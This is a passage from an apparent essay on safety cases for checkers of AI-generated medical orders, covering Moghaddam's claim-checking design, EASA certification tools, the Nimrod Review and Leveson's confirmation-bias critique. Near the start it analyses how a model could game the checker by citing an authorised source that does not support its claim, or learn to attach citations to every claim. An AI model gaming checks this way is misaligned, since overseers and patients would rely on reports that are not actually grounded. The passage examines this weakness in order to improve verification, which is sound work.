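The required steps would help with the TMP/Sulfa order. If the policy demanded a claim about past reactions, the model could not produce an acceptable graph without one. The fifth check would also give an investigator much of what they need.

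The first check is the weak point because it confirms that a claim has evidence but not that the evidence supports it. The model could write that the patient has never reacted to TMP/Sulfa and cite the current drug list. The list is an authorised source, and the graph is complete and consistent, so the claim would pass. Moghaddam says that unsupported claims cannot enter the record, but his checks guarantee only that unsourced claims cannot enter without a label. A model that gets repeated attempts may also learn from the explanations to attach some citation to every claim.

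Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples but has not tested it experimentally. He acknowledges that formal rules may miss the context of a decision and that the policy behind them may be biased or wrong. He leaves better handling of conflicting claims to future work, and the grounded extension could help with this.

Companies are developing similar tools for certification. According to AVweb, one finalist in EASA's September competition was Xcert AI, which helps engineers with certification and compliance requirements. If such a tool drafted the safety case for a checker, EASA's principle about full and independent verification would apply to the draft. Reviewers would have to check the draft's claims and also look for doubts the tool left out.

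### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Some safety experts doubt that safety cases do much good. The Nimrod Review, the British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft over Afghanistan, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the danger that destroyed it.

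Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more generally that arguing for a system's safety invites confirmation bias. A team that sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should spend their time looking for ways a system could be unsafe.

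An argument-based checker seems especially exposed to this problem. After a year, the hospital would have thousands of records in which the checker gave sensible reasons for sensible verdicts, and these would look impressive in a safety case. But the records of the harmful orders it approved would look just as sensible, because nobody would have raised the decisive argument against those orders.

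The Nimrod Review criticised a badly made safety case, but it recommended making safety cases better and shorter rather than abolishing them. Going back to standards that prescribe each step of development would not free a team from paperwork. Murugesan and colleagues point out that the evidence under those standards is often overwhelming and largely unstructured, so reviewers struggle with it too.

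Assurance 2.0 also addresses Leveson's criticism directly, by making the search for defeaters part of the method. People writing a safety case are supposed to include counterclaims, and even whole counter-cases that argue against the system. Murugesan and colleagues say that this reduces confirmation bias, which is plausible, but they offer no measurements. A team under pressure could easily fill its diagram with weak doubts it already knows how to answer. Defeaters are more useful if they come from people who gain nothing from approval, such as a pharmacist from another hospital.

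Researchers could test the claim fairly cheaply by planting ten faults in the documents for an invented drug checker, asking some teams to write an ordinary safety case and others to write one with defeaters, and counting how many faults each team found. A third group should write no safety case and spend the same number of hours trying to show that the checker is dangerous. If that group found the most faults, the result would strongly support Leveson's argument.
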